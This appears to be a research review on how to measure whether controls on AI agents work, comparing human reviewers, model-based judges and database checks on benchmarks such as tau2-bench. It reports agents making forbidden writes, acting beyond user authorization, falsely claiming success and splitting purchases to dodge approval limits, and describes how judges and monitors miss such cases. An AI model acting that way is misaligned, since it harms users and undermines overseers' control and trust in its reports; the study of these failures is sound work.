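# Who decides whether a control on an AI agent worked: the reliability of human reviewers, model-based judges and outcome records

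## What has to be judged before a control's effectiveness can be measured?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing records in a database. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read them, so the people who deploy agents add controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or reverse unwanted actions. According to Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, a control can allow, deny, delay or reshape an action while the agent is working, or escalate it to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three designs, modelled on real systems, for everyday tasks such as email and travel. In the first, a person approves each action. In the second, a model reviews each action. In the third, the user writes standing rules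 about what the agent may spend, send, delete or read.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) records a case from a simulated airline in which a customer asked a customer-service agent to cancel a booking. The airline's policy forbade the cancellation, so the agent should have refused. Instead, it called the cancellation tool, the database changed, and the conversation ended politely. A run is one such task from start to finish, with its full record of messages and tool calls. Suppose the airline then puts a control in front of the cancellation tool to refuse forbidden cancellations and let the others through. To learn whether it works, the airline has to count how often the control does each.

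### Four outcomes and two rates

Every attempted cancellation is either a violation or legitimate, and the control either stops it or lets it through. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 cancellations and 20 are violations. The base rate, which is the share of all actions that are violations, is then 2%.

| | Violations | Legitimate actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control stopped the action | 15 (violation stopped) | 49 (legitimate action blocked) | 64 |
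| Control let the action through | 5 (violation missed) | 931 (legitimate action allowed) | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The control let through 5 of the 20 true violations, so its miss rate is 25%. It stopped 49 of the 980 legitimate actions, so its false-block rate is 5%.

A single accuracy figure would hide both kinds of error. This control is right about 946 of 1,000 actions, but allowing every action would be right about 980, because nearly everything the agent attempts is legitimate. Koch therefore asks evaluators for a control's precision and recall on harmful actions, and for the benign actions it wrongly blocks. Recall, which is one minus the miss rate, is 75% here. Precision, the share of stopped actions that were harmful, is only 23% (15 of 64), even though the control wrongly blocks just one legitimate action in twenty.

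### The verdict has to come from elsewhere

The control's log contains only the totals in the right-hand column, 64 actions stopped and 936 let through. Splitting those totals into violations and legitimate actions requires a separate verdict on each action. If the airline used the control's decisions as the verdicts, every stopped action would count as a violation and every allowed action as legitimate. Both error rates would then be zero, even if the control blocked actions at random.

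An organization could save work by reviewing only the 64 stopped actions and assuming that the rest were fine. The false-block rate would barely change, because 49 out of 985 is still about 5%. But the miss rate would come out as zero, because all five missed violations are among the 936 actions that nobody reviewed. The organization could therefore make a sound estimate of how often its control blocks acceptable actions, but it couldn't estimate how often the control misses violations.

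A block does not prove a violation either. Im found that some approval steps had rejected an agent's actions on valid requests because the summary of evidence they received lacked the order status and the customer's authentication.

The adjudicator is whoever or whatever supplies the missing verdict. That verdict becomes the reference label when it is used as the standard for scoring the control.

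Auditors of ordinary computer systems work with a similar separation. In SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing security and privacy controls (NIST, 2022), *control effectiveness* is a measure of whether a control contributes to reducing security or privacy risk. The guide defines a control assessment, the activity that establishes effectiveness, as testing or evaluating how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

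For the airline, correct implementation means that every route to the cancellation tool passes through the check, which an auditor can confirm from the configuration. Operating as intended means that the check looks up the right fare rule and blocks the cancellation when the rule applies, and trial inputs can largely show this. The desired outcome is that forbidden cancellations stop and permitted ones go through. Of the three, only this one needs the table, and therefore the reference labels. NIST's catalogue of controls also provides for independent assessors, who do not "assess their own work".

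### Policy, authorization and harm

An adjudicator needs a specific question, but "was this a bad action?" combines at least three that often have different answers: whether the action violated policy, whether it went beyond what the user had authorized, and whether it caused harm.

In the booking case, the agent cancelled the booking as the customer asked, but this broke the airline's policy. The agent was allowed to cancel bookings in general, so its access to the tool does not show whether this cancellation was permitted. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built the test set in *AgentPolicyForge* so that every violating call uses a tool the policy permits but breaks the policy in its details. For example, a policy may allow the agent to use a transfer tool but cap each transfer at $500. They also warn that a call can execute successfully and still break the policy, so an absence of error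 messages is very weak evidence of compliance.

An agent can exceed its authorization without causing harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, open with a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages are promotions and Emily loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. In their benchmark of 286 tasks, agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and 36.6% of those cases came from tasks in which the overstep did no direct safety or privacy harm. An adjudicator looking only for such harm would have cleared more than a third of the oversteps. Conversely, Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes agents that set back another agent's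 work while acting on their own assigned resources, within the scope they had received.

A control's score depends on whether actions are labeled for authorization or for harm. Suppose a control had stopped Emily's agent from deleting the promotions, a deletion that was unauthorized but harmless. This would count as a stopped violation if the label is for authorization, but as a blocked legitimate action if the label is for harm, which would lower the control's score even though it did its job. It is therefore best to use "violation" only for an action that the stated policy or the user's authorization did not allow, and to record harm separately.

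Evaluators who judge an agent's actions by whether the user authorized them must still decide what counts as authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applied several definitions to the same agent behaviour. The measured rate of unauthorized changes was 15.2% under the default definition, 13.3% when the definition allowed extra operations on an item the user had already authorized the agent to change, and 7.6% when it counted only changes visible to outsiders. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its definition of a violation, and miss rates based on different definitions are not comparable.

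### Calls and runs

The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. A control usually decides about one tool call at a time, while a user experiences the whole run. Let p be the probability that the control wrongly blocks any one legitimate call. It leaves that call alone with probability 1 − p, and it leaves all n calls of a run alone, if its errors are independent, with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm in the run is therefore

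1 − (1 − p)^n

If a control is wrong on 0.4% of legitimate calls (one in 250) and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%, of legitimate runs of 200 calls. A vendor could truthfully report either the 0.4% or the 55%.

The assumption that false alarms occur independently is doubtful. If an odd phrase in the customer's request sets off the control, it will probably do so repeatedly within that run, which concentrates the false alarms in a few runs. In the extreme case, where either every call in a run raises an alarm or none does, the share of runs with a false alarm is 0.4%.

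Measurements by Shang and colleagues show that the relation between per-call and per-run error rates can vary widely between controls. They gave two guard models the same proposed calls to allow or block. Clef-Flash wrongly blocked 4.69% of compliant calls, and 12.15% of benign runs contained at least one block. PolicyGuard-4B wrongly blocked 2.43% of compliant calls, but only 2.80% of benign runs contained a block. Clef-Flash's rate was therefore about twice PolicyGuard-4B's per call but more than four times as high per run. The formula is useful as a warning, but counting the affected runs is a better way to get the run-level rate.

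Misses can also accumulate when an agent may try again after a refusal. If it makes five attempts at a forbidden action and the control independently misses each one with probability 10%, at least one attempt gets through 41% of the time. The measured result therefore depends heavily on what happens after a block. Shang and colleagues count a hostile run against the guard only when a violating call executes before the first block, which in effect assumes that the first block ends the attack.

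The unit also determines how much the adjudicator has to read. Koch points out that an agent can look harmless at each step and still produce an unacceptable sequence. Suppose a company requires a person's approval for purchases above €5,000, and its purchasing agent splits one purchase into two orders of €3,000. Neither order exceeds the limit on its own. Zhang and colleagues judge the full run for this sort of reason. They count a run as out of authorization if it contains any action specified in advance as beyond the assignment.

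### Adjudicators and their errors

Several kinds of adjudicator could give the verdict on the cancelled booking:

- A human reviewer reads the record of the run and compares it with the airline's policy.
- A model-based judge is a language model that receives the record, sometimes with the policy attached, and returns a verdict.
- A planted case is a test request whose correct verdict is known in advance, such as a request to cancel a booking that the tester has made non-cancellable.
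- A state check is a fixed rule that compares what the database recorded with what the policy allowed or the task required.
- An outcome record is later evidence of harm or its absence, such as an incident report, a reversed cancellation or a complaint.

Rule checks, model-based judges and human reviewers can be used together. Shang and colleagues kept a test case only if an executable rule check gave a definite verdict and a person approved the model-based judge's label. But this filter probably removes the cases that are hardest to judge.

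Adjudicators, like controls, can miss violations or mistake legitimate actions for violations. An adjudicator's sensitivity is the share of true violations it recognises, and its specificity is the share of legitimate actions it clears. When violations are rare, even a small shortfall in specificity produces many false violations relative to the real ones. In the airline's table, which has only 20 real violations, an adjudicator with 99% specificity would wrongly label about ten of the 980 legitimate cancellations as violations.

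Reliability is whether repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree, while validity is whether a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. Im takes this distinction from measurement theory and applies it to the evaluation of agents. An adjudicator that cleared every run with a polite ending would be perfectly reliable, but it would clear the forbidden cancellation every time. High reliability therefore doesn't show that the verdicts are right, though low reliability does show that some are wrong, because two conflicting verdicts on the same question cannot both be right.

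The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Shang and colleagues had 100 of their test cases reviewed blind, and the review agreed with the reference labels on 98%. Their test sets contain equal numbers of violations and compliant cases. Two raters who each assigned "violation" to half the cases at random would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96. Most real deployments have a less even mix of verdicts, so chance agreement would be higher and the same 98% would yield a lower kappa. Shang and colleagues present their figure as agreement on the reviewed sample, not as the accuracy of the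 whole test. A high kappa also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because two reviewers who misread the same fare rule in the same way could still score 1.

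## How much does the choice of adjudicator change the result?

The agents' success rate on the same 2,160 customer-service runs is 53%, 77% or 96%, depending on the adjudicator. These figures are calculated from verdicts that Im collected in tau2-bench, the public benchmark that the forbidden airline cancellation also came from. In tau2-bench, an agent talks with a simulated customer and reads and changes a company's database under a written policy. Im ran two agent models (GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025) on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks under four arrangements of controls, and repeated each combination three times. Four automatic adjudicators then scored every run.

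### What each adjudicator received

| Adjudicator | Information it received |
|---|---|
| Database comparison | The final database, the agent's actions and the full answer key for the task |
| Judge | The conversation, the tool calls with their results, and the simulated customer's instructions |
| Judge with policy | The same material, plus the company's policy document |
| Write rule | Whether the task called for any change to the database, and whether a change occurred |

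The database comparison is the benchmark's own scoring method. A company running a live service has no answer key, so it often asks a language model to read the record instead, and Im's judge (GPT-4.1 mini) represents that practice. The write rule uses no model and passes a run if the agent made a write (a change to the database) when the task called for one, or made none when the task called for none. It ignores the content of the write, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking would pass as long as the task called for some cancellation.

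Im asked the judge for two verdicts on each run, and they matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database comparison failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that it passed.

Agreement between the judge and the database comparison looks even worse when measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The judge passed about 96% of runs and the database comparison passed about 53%, so they would agree on about 53% of runs by chance. They actually agreed on 56.2%, which gives a kappa of (0.562 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.07, barely above chance. The judge's agreement with itself also drops, to a kappa of roughly 0.8, because a judge that passes nearly every run will usually give the same verdict twice by chance.

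### Checking the verdicts against people

Disagreement between adjudicators doesn't show which one is wrong, so Im drew a sample of 120 runs, and two people labeled each one independently. They judged whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They saw the policy, the full conversation and the record of writes, but not the answer key or any automatic verdict.

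One annotator was Im, the study's only author, and the other was a colleague at the same company. Both knew the policy, yet they often disagreed:

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Right decision about writing | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Policy compliance, first attempt | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Policy compliance, second attempt | 74.2% | 0.31 |

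Between the two attempts at labelling policy compliance, the annotators met and agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. Raw agreement rose, but kappa didn't, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining disagreements, which affected 80 of 360 labels, by discussion. The main results on request handling and write decisions held when Im left out those 80 labels.

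Based on the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, about 57% of requests were handled correctly. The database comparison matched the human label on 81.8% of runs, the write rule on 76.6%, the judge with the policy on 62.2% and the judge without it on 58.4%. Passing every run would have matched the human label on 56.8%.

Most of the judge's errors were false passes. It passed roughly 92% of the runs that the annotators considered failures, while the database comparison passed roughly 16% of them. However, the database comparison failed more of the runs that the annotators considered successes, about a fifth of them.

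*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found the same two tendencies for agents that use websites. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs on tasks such as shopping and updating IT records. When a benchmark's fixed rules counted a run as a success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules identified only 55.9% of the successes the experts found. One rule rejected a full sentence naming the correct park because it accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park". None of the 12 model-based judges reached 70% precision, which means that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures.

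These errors can reverse a comparison between two agents. On WebArena, one of the five task collections in the study, the success rates were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead, but both automatic methods put it behind. The expert labels aren't perfect either. A second expert relabeled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of the success verdicts.

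Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unwanted side effects, which is closer to what a control is supposed to stop. They tested a GPT-4o mini judge on this question with four versions of the input, and experts found the problem in only about 7% of the runs it flagged. A team using that judge to look for violations would investigate about 14 runs for each real case.

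### The forbidden writes

In Im's labeled sample, the annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes, meaning changes to the database in tasks that called for none. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy.

Shortened records might have explained the judge's errors, since 57 of the 120 conversations exceeded its length limit. Im therefore repeated the test with complete records and added two stronger judges from the same vendor, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how each adjudicator did on the 11 forbidden writes, on all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent made the wrong decision about writing, and on the 55 runs they considered correct in every respect.

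| Adjudicator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Database comparison | 0 | 40 | 9 |

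The write rule's perfect score on forbidden writes is true by definition. Im counted a run in that column if the annotators considered the write decision wrong and a write had occurred in a task that called for none. The write rule checks for exactly the second condition, so it could not have missed any of the 11 runs. The column is therefore useful for evaluating the judges but not the rule.

The 53 wrong write decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them, including all 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent never made a required change. It missed 29, and in 25 of those the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, but it also failed 11 fully correct runs, compared with two for the rule. Im found no significant difference between the two in overall agreement with the annotators, though the intervals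 are too wide to show that they are equally good.

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. Im's weighted figures imply that it would have failed about 85% of all 2,160 runs. A judge that failed every run would also catch every forbidden write, so the zero in GPT-5.6 Sol's row is weak evidence that it could tell forbidden writes from permitted ones.

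Eleven cases are also very few. If they were independent, a judge that passed 6 of 11 could have a true pass rate anywhere between about 23% and 83%. But several runs can come from the same task and fail in the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. The finding that the GPT-4.1 judges passed nearly all of the forbidden writes is better supported than any exact rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

To use the write rule, a company would have to know in advance whether each task requires a write. Im suggests specifying this for each type of request. That would work for requests that should never change the database, such as questions about baggage. It wouldn't work for cancellations, because two customers can make the same request when the policy allows the agent to cancel only one of their bookings. Someone would have to apply the policy to each booking before using the rule, and that is most of the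 adjudicator's job.

### Why more information helped so little

The policy made almost no difference to the two GPT-4.1 judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a similar result with newer agents and judges from several vendors. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from tau2-bench's public leaderboard. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of them as failures, and in 616 of those the agent ended by claiming success, for example by telling the customer that a refund had gone through. Advani calls these false successes.

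Advani then tested whether five judge models could tell false successes from real ones in a sample of 295 runs. The judges were scored by AUROC, here the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of model and instructions reached 0.64. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of them scored 0.63. The test covered only failures that the agent had presented as successes, although Im cites it as evidence that judges are poor at identifying failed runs in general.

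The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Three judges that Advani examined scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more favourably, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases such as "successfully processed" than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the database. This would explain why the judge in Im's study passed a forbidden cancellation that ended politely. Wording can't fully explain the judges' errors, however, because judges did no better on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where they received only a list of the agent's calls and no closing message.

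A simple classifier trained on the vocabulary of the runs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It had an advantage over the judges because it had learned from labeled examples of the failure it was meant to detect. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.7. A company would therefore need labeled runs of its own before using such a classifier, and would still have to find an adjudicator to label them.

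Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages of failed runs for certain phrases. A person who checked 200 of the resulting labels agreed with 91.5% of them, but the search did not establish whether the agent had done what it claimed. An agent that made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it could therefore count as a false success, so the category probably mixes claims about actions that never happened with violations of the kind Im studied.

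### Policy compliance

None of Im's four main adjudicators matched the human labels on policy compliance as often as a rule that always answers "compliant" would. The rule would match on 68.8% of runs, while the four adjudicators matched on 59.5% to 67.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy matched on 46.0%. The human labels are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed (kappa was about 0.3). Im therefore declines to rank the adjudicators on compliance, but the result still gives a company no reason to trust any of them on it.

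Part of the difficulty is deciding what compliance means. Im's annotators looked at the final state, while *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked at what the agent had checked before it acted. In one of its examples, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes the database comparison, but a dishonest customer would have obtained the same cancellation.

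To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues used a tool that turns each policy rule into code. For every write, they replayed the code to see which facts the rule depended on, then searched earlier in the run for a lookup that supplied those facts. If there was none, the agent had acted without the required check. They ran six agent models four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark.

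Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the runs with a write reached the correct final state even though the agent had skipped a required check. Most often, the agent changed a flight without confirming that the new one was available. These figures are shares of runs, although Im cites them as shares of calls. The database comparison passes all of these runs, so its verdicts can't serve as reference labels for a control meant to enforce the checks.

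Even this measurement depended heavily on the choice of adjudicator. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand and found skipped checks in 7% of the runs of each of two agents. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found the same 7%. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex failed to detect lookups that the agents had made, and put the rates at 17% and 20%. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4's code because it had done best in this comparison, so its perfect score may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

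At the rates Rabinovich and colleagues found, skipped lookups are too rare to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed 40 of 55 correct runs in Im's study. They could account for some of the failures, since a judge that has the policy might fail a run for a missing lookup that the annotators ignored.

### Testing a control with different adjudicators

Im also tested whether controls reduced forbidden writes. In the baseline, the agent had no controls. In the other three arrangements, a verifier (GPT-4.1 mini with the policy) checked each proposed write. The first only recorded the verifier's objections and let the write proceed. The second sent each objection back to the agent, which could revise its proposal up to twice. The last version then went through even if the verifier still objected. Only the third could block a write and end the run.

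Without controls, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Of these 60 runs, 58 were among the 300 airline runs, whose tasks are designed to tempt the agent to break the policy, and two were among the 240 retail runs. The overall rate is specific to these agents and tasks, so a company should not expect the same rate in its own service.

Im's paired counts imply that the version with blocking reduced the total from 60 to 54. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The most favourable result was for GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, where 11 runs had a forbidden write only without the controls and 4 had one only with them. With so few cases, the tests could easily miss a modest benefit.

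In retail, where the controls had almost nothing to prevent, they may have done harm. Judged by the write rule, 17 of GPT-4.1's retail runs succeeded without controls and failed with blocking, while 4 did the reverse. This difference wasn't significant after correction either. Im traced two of the failed runs step by step and attributed the failures to the incomplete evidence summaries mentioned earlier.

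The verifier received a digest of the conversation's 20 most recent messages, each cut after 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it kept only the last eight messages. In one run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never received it. The verifier rejected the change five times and then blocked it. In the other, shortening the digest removed the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. Tool results exceeded 800 characters 59.4% of the time in retail and 27.5% in airline, which fits the pattern. But Im did not repair the digest and repeat the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the retail difference the digest caused.

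The judge passed both of these retail runs, while the database comparison failed them. A company that relied on this judge would not have counted either run as a wrongly blocked request. It would also have missed nearly all the forbidden writes the controls were meant to prevent, and could have concluded that its agents hardly needed controls.

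## When can human reviewers be trusted?

Im measured the judges' errors against labels made by two people who often disagreed with each other about policy compliance. Evaluators usually treat human verdicts as the standard for every other adjudicator, so a reviewer's mistake becomes part of the measured error of the judge or the control.

To judge the forbidden airline cancellation, a reviewer first reads the customer's request and the fare rules, then searches the agent's tool calls and their results for the facts the rules depend on, such as the fare class and the time of booking. The reviewer then checks that the cancellation went through and decides whether the rules allowed it. Each step can go wrong. The record may not contain the fare class, the reviewer may overlook it among hundreds of lines, or the rule may have two reasonable readings.

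### Missing evidence and long records

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs. In the airline case, a reviewer who saw only the output, without the fare rule and the booking record, could not recognise the violation.

Reviewers can have the evidence they need and still misjudge the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. The researchers knew which was which, so they could compare participants' confidence with their accuracy. Participants often missed the silent defects while highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, or had that evidence and misread it. A fuller record would help reviewers who lack evidence but not those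 who misread it.

Reviewers can also miss errors when records are long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which interleaved the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this interface, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

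An organization therefore has to test its reviewers' accuracy on some runs whose correct verdict it already knows, because speed and confidence aren't reliable signs of accuracy. Participants in both experiments checked work as users would, rather than applying a written policy to a finished record. The results are good evidence of the kinds of mistake people make, but they don't provide an error rate for trained adjudicators.

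### Why did one pair agree more than another?

Most studies of agents have no known correct answers for their runs, so they report how often reviewers agree. Two benchmarks from 2026 reported very different levels of agreement for similar-sounding work.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in simulated workplaces where a user pushes the agent to do something unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants a building permit closed before a deadline, although the fire-safety inspection is still pending. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with ambiguous or malicious instructions. In both studies, a language model judged the runs, and people then labeled a sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

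| | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Four students with AI backgrounds, working as two pairs | Two people from the project with backgrounds in agents and agent safety |
| Basis for the verdict | Written guidelines and a short reference on the safety boundary | A safety criterion written for each case |
| Possible labels | Safe or unsafe | Safe, unsafe or execution failed |
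| Both annotators agreed | 128 of 160 runs (80.0%) | 210 of 216 runs (97.2%) |
| Judge matched the shared label | 109 of 128 (85.2%) | 202 of 210 (96.2%) |

Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the gap. Neither team reports a kappa for these labels, but the benchmarks' overall results allow a rough estimate. Jia and colleagues' judges called about 47% of all runs unsafe. If the sample was similar, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.6. Chen and colleagues took equal numbers of runs from three models that their judge had found safe about 79%, 15% and 5% of the time, so about a third of the sample would be safe. Ignoring the "execution failed" label, chance agreement would be about 56% and kappa about 0.94.

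The criteria may explain part of the difference. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" using the office login. The criterion requires the agent to notice, before booking, that it has no list of names and that several accounts exist. An annotator can check for those two things without deciding what "safe" means. Jia and colleagues' annotators had to judge whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout the run, and they had less detailed guidance on how to apply those boundaries.

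The cases may also have been easier. If the sample resembled the full benchmark, someone could match the judge about 86% of the time without reading any runs, by labeling every run by Chen and colleagues' safest model "safe" and every other run "unsafe". Jia and colleagues attribute their remaining disagreement to borderline runs but did not measure how difficult the runs were.

Chen and colleagues' annotators may also have agreed because they had worked on the same project, since colleagues can develop a common way of resolving an unclear criterion. Jia and colleagues' students may have had less time to think. Each of the four spent two hours on the task, and together they produced 320 safety labels, which leaves at most about 90 seconds per run.

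Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. An evaluator could investigate it by giving both kinds of annotator the same runs, once with general guidelines and once with criteria for each case.

Jia and colleagues provide better evidence that agreement between reviewers depends on the question, because they asked several questions about the same 160 runs. Annotators agreed on 75.6% of judgments about the agent's progress on its task, compared with 83.1% of judgments about whether it had refused or stopped unnecessarily. The same pairs of people judged the same runs on both questions, although a different mix of answers could account for some of the difference. A single figure for "human agreement" can therefore be misleading even within one study.

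The judges' scores in the table exclude the runs on which each team's annotators disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. Jia and colleagues also report that their judge agreed with 78.1% of all the individual labels. This figure is lower than the score in the table because the judge could match only one of the two annotators on each of the 32 disputed runs.

### Expertise and fatigue

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took far more care with their annotators. They broke 305 computer tasks into smaller goals and had people label every step an agent took. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of similar work. They also had to pass tests of English, Linux and the labelling procedure, and only those with technical training received tasks that involved code. Labelling a task took five to 20 hours. The researchers barred annotators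 from using language models and looked for signs that they had, such as repetitive answers or implausible working times.

Two people working independently agreed closely, but not equally on every question:

| Question about each step | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Which goal was the agent pursuing? | 0.987 |
| Did the step complete the goal? | 0.940 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Was the goal feasible? | 0.847 |

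The lower figures are for questions that require more interpretation. If an option seems to be missing from a menu, for instance, the goal may look impossible until someone opens the right submenu. A step that adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. Screening and ample time did not remove this difference.

These kappas are much higher than the roughly 0.3 that Im found for policy compliance, but Wang and colleagues' annotators had a different task. They judged what an agent was doing and whether it had succeeded, not whether a policy or a user had allowed it. Their results support training annotators carefully and matching them to tasks, but the same training might not produce as much agreement about violations.

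Much less is known about how fatigue affects people who review agents. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) criticises evaluations of approval steps for assuming a perfect reviewer who is always available. Turan treats attention as a limited resource that each request depletes, and models what happens when an attacker floods the reviewer with requests. Turan presents these modelling results as a reason to conduct a human study. They do not establish how many runs a person can review before accuracy falls.

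Organizations could measure how reliable their reviewers are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. It also suggests monitoring the time spent on each decision, the age of the queue and how often reviewers override the system, and inserting known bad outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. This last test is the most useful for an adjudicator, because missing more of the bad outputs late in a shift is direct evidence of a decline, while a falling review time may mean that a reviewer is getting tired or getting better at the job.

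### Seeing another verdict first

A reviewer who already knows that a control blocked an action, or that a judge called it unsafe, may look for reasons to agree. If so, the reviewer's label is no longer an independent test of the control or the judge. Jia and colleagues avoided this by hiding the judge's verdict, as did Chen and colleagues. But because both teams hid it from all their reviewers, their results can't show how much difference hiding it made.

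In the study by Shang and colleagues, by contrast, the person who approved the judge's labels could have deferred to them. The study's separate blind review is therefore stronger evidence that the labels are correct than those approvals are.

The same problem arises when one person checks another's work. Wang and colleagues first planned to have an experienced reviewer comment on an annotator's labels. The reviewers were good at finding specific faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. The researchers therefore had the reviewer label the task independently first. The software then highlights where the two sets of labels differ, and the reviewer gives the annotator feedback.

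Wang and colleagues calculated the kappas above from the labels made before this exchange. Agreement on the corrected labels could have been higher simply because one person had told the other what to change. An organization that wants to report reliability should therefore save the original labels, even if it uses the corrected ones to score its control.

### Giving people and judges the same information

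A human reviewer and a model-based judge may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference in a test of agents that work with images and apps. Three experts labeled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same material as the judge, including its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of the changes to the database.

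On average, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.78. By majority vote, the experts passed 44 runs and failed 56, and the main judge agreed with the majority on 86. The judge and the experts had the same material, so the 14 disagreements can't be explained by one side lacking information.

This protocol is suited to testing whether a judge reasons from the evidence as people do, but less suited to testing whether the evidence is sufficient. A person given only the shortened digest that misled Im's verifier might well have blocked the same valid request. The person and the verifier would then have agreed, and the evaluator would not have learned that the order status was missing.

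An organization that wants reference labels for a control should give its reviewers the full record, even if the control received only part of it. To find out why the control failed, the organization can ask other reviewers to judge the same cases using only the part the control received. If reviewers get a case right with the full record but wrong with the partial one, missing information probably caused the failure.

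Ma and colleagues also show why one careful annotator isn't enough. One person judged whether the simulated user behaved plausibly in each of 100 runs, and found 10 failures. The judge agreed with this person on 77% of runs but identified only four of the 10 failures, and kappa was 0.14. Without a second annotator, we can't estimate how reliable those 10 labels were, so the low kappa could reflect the judge's mistakes, the person's or both.

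### Errors introduced after the review

A correct human verdict can still become a wrong reference label. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system in which professional reviewers marked clauses that violated company rules and explained their decisions. A program then converted this feedback into labels. It labeled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

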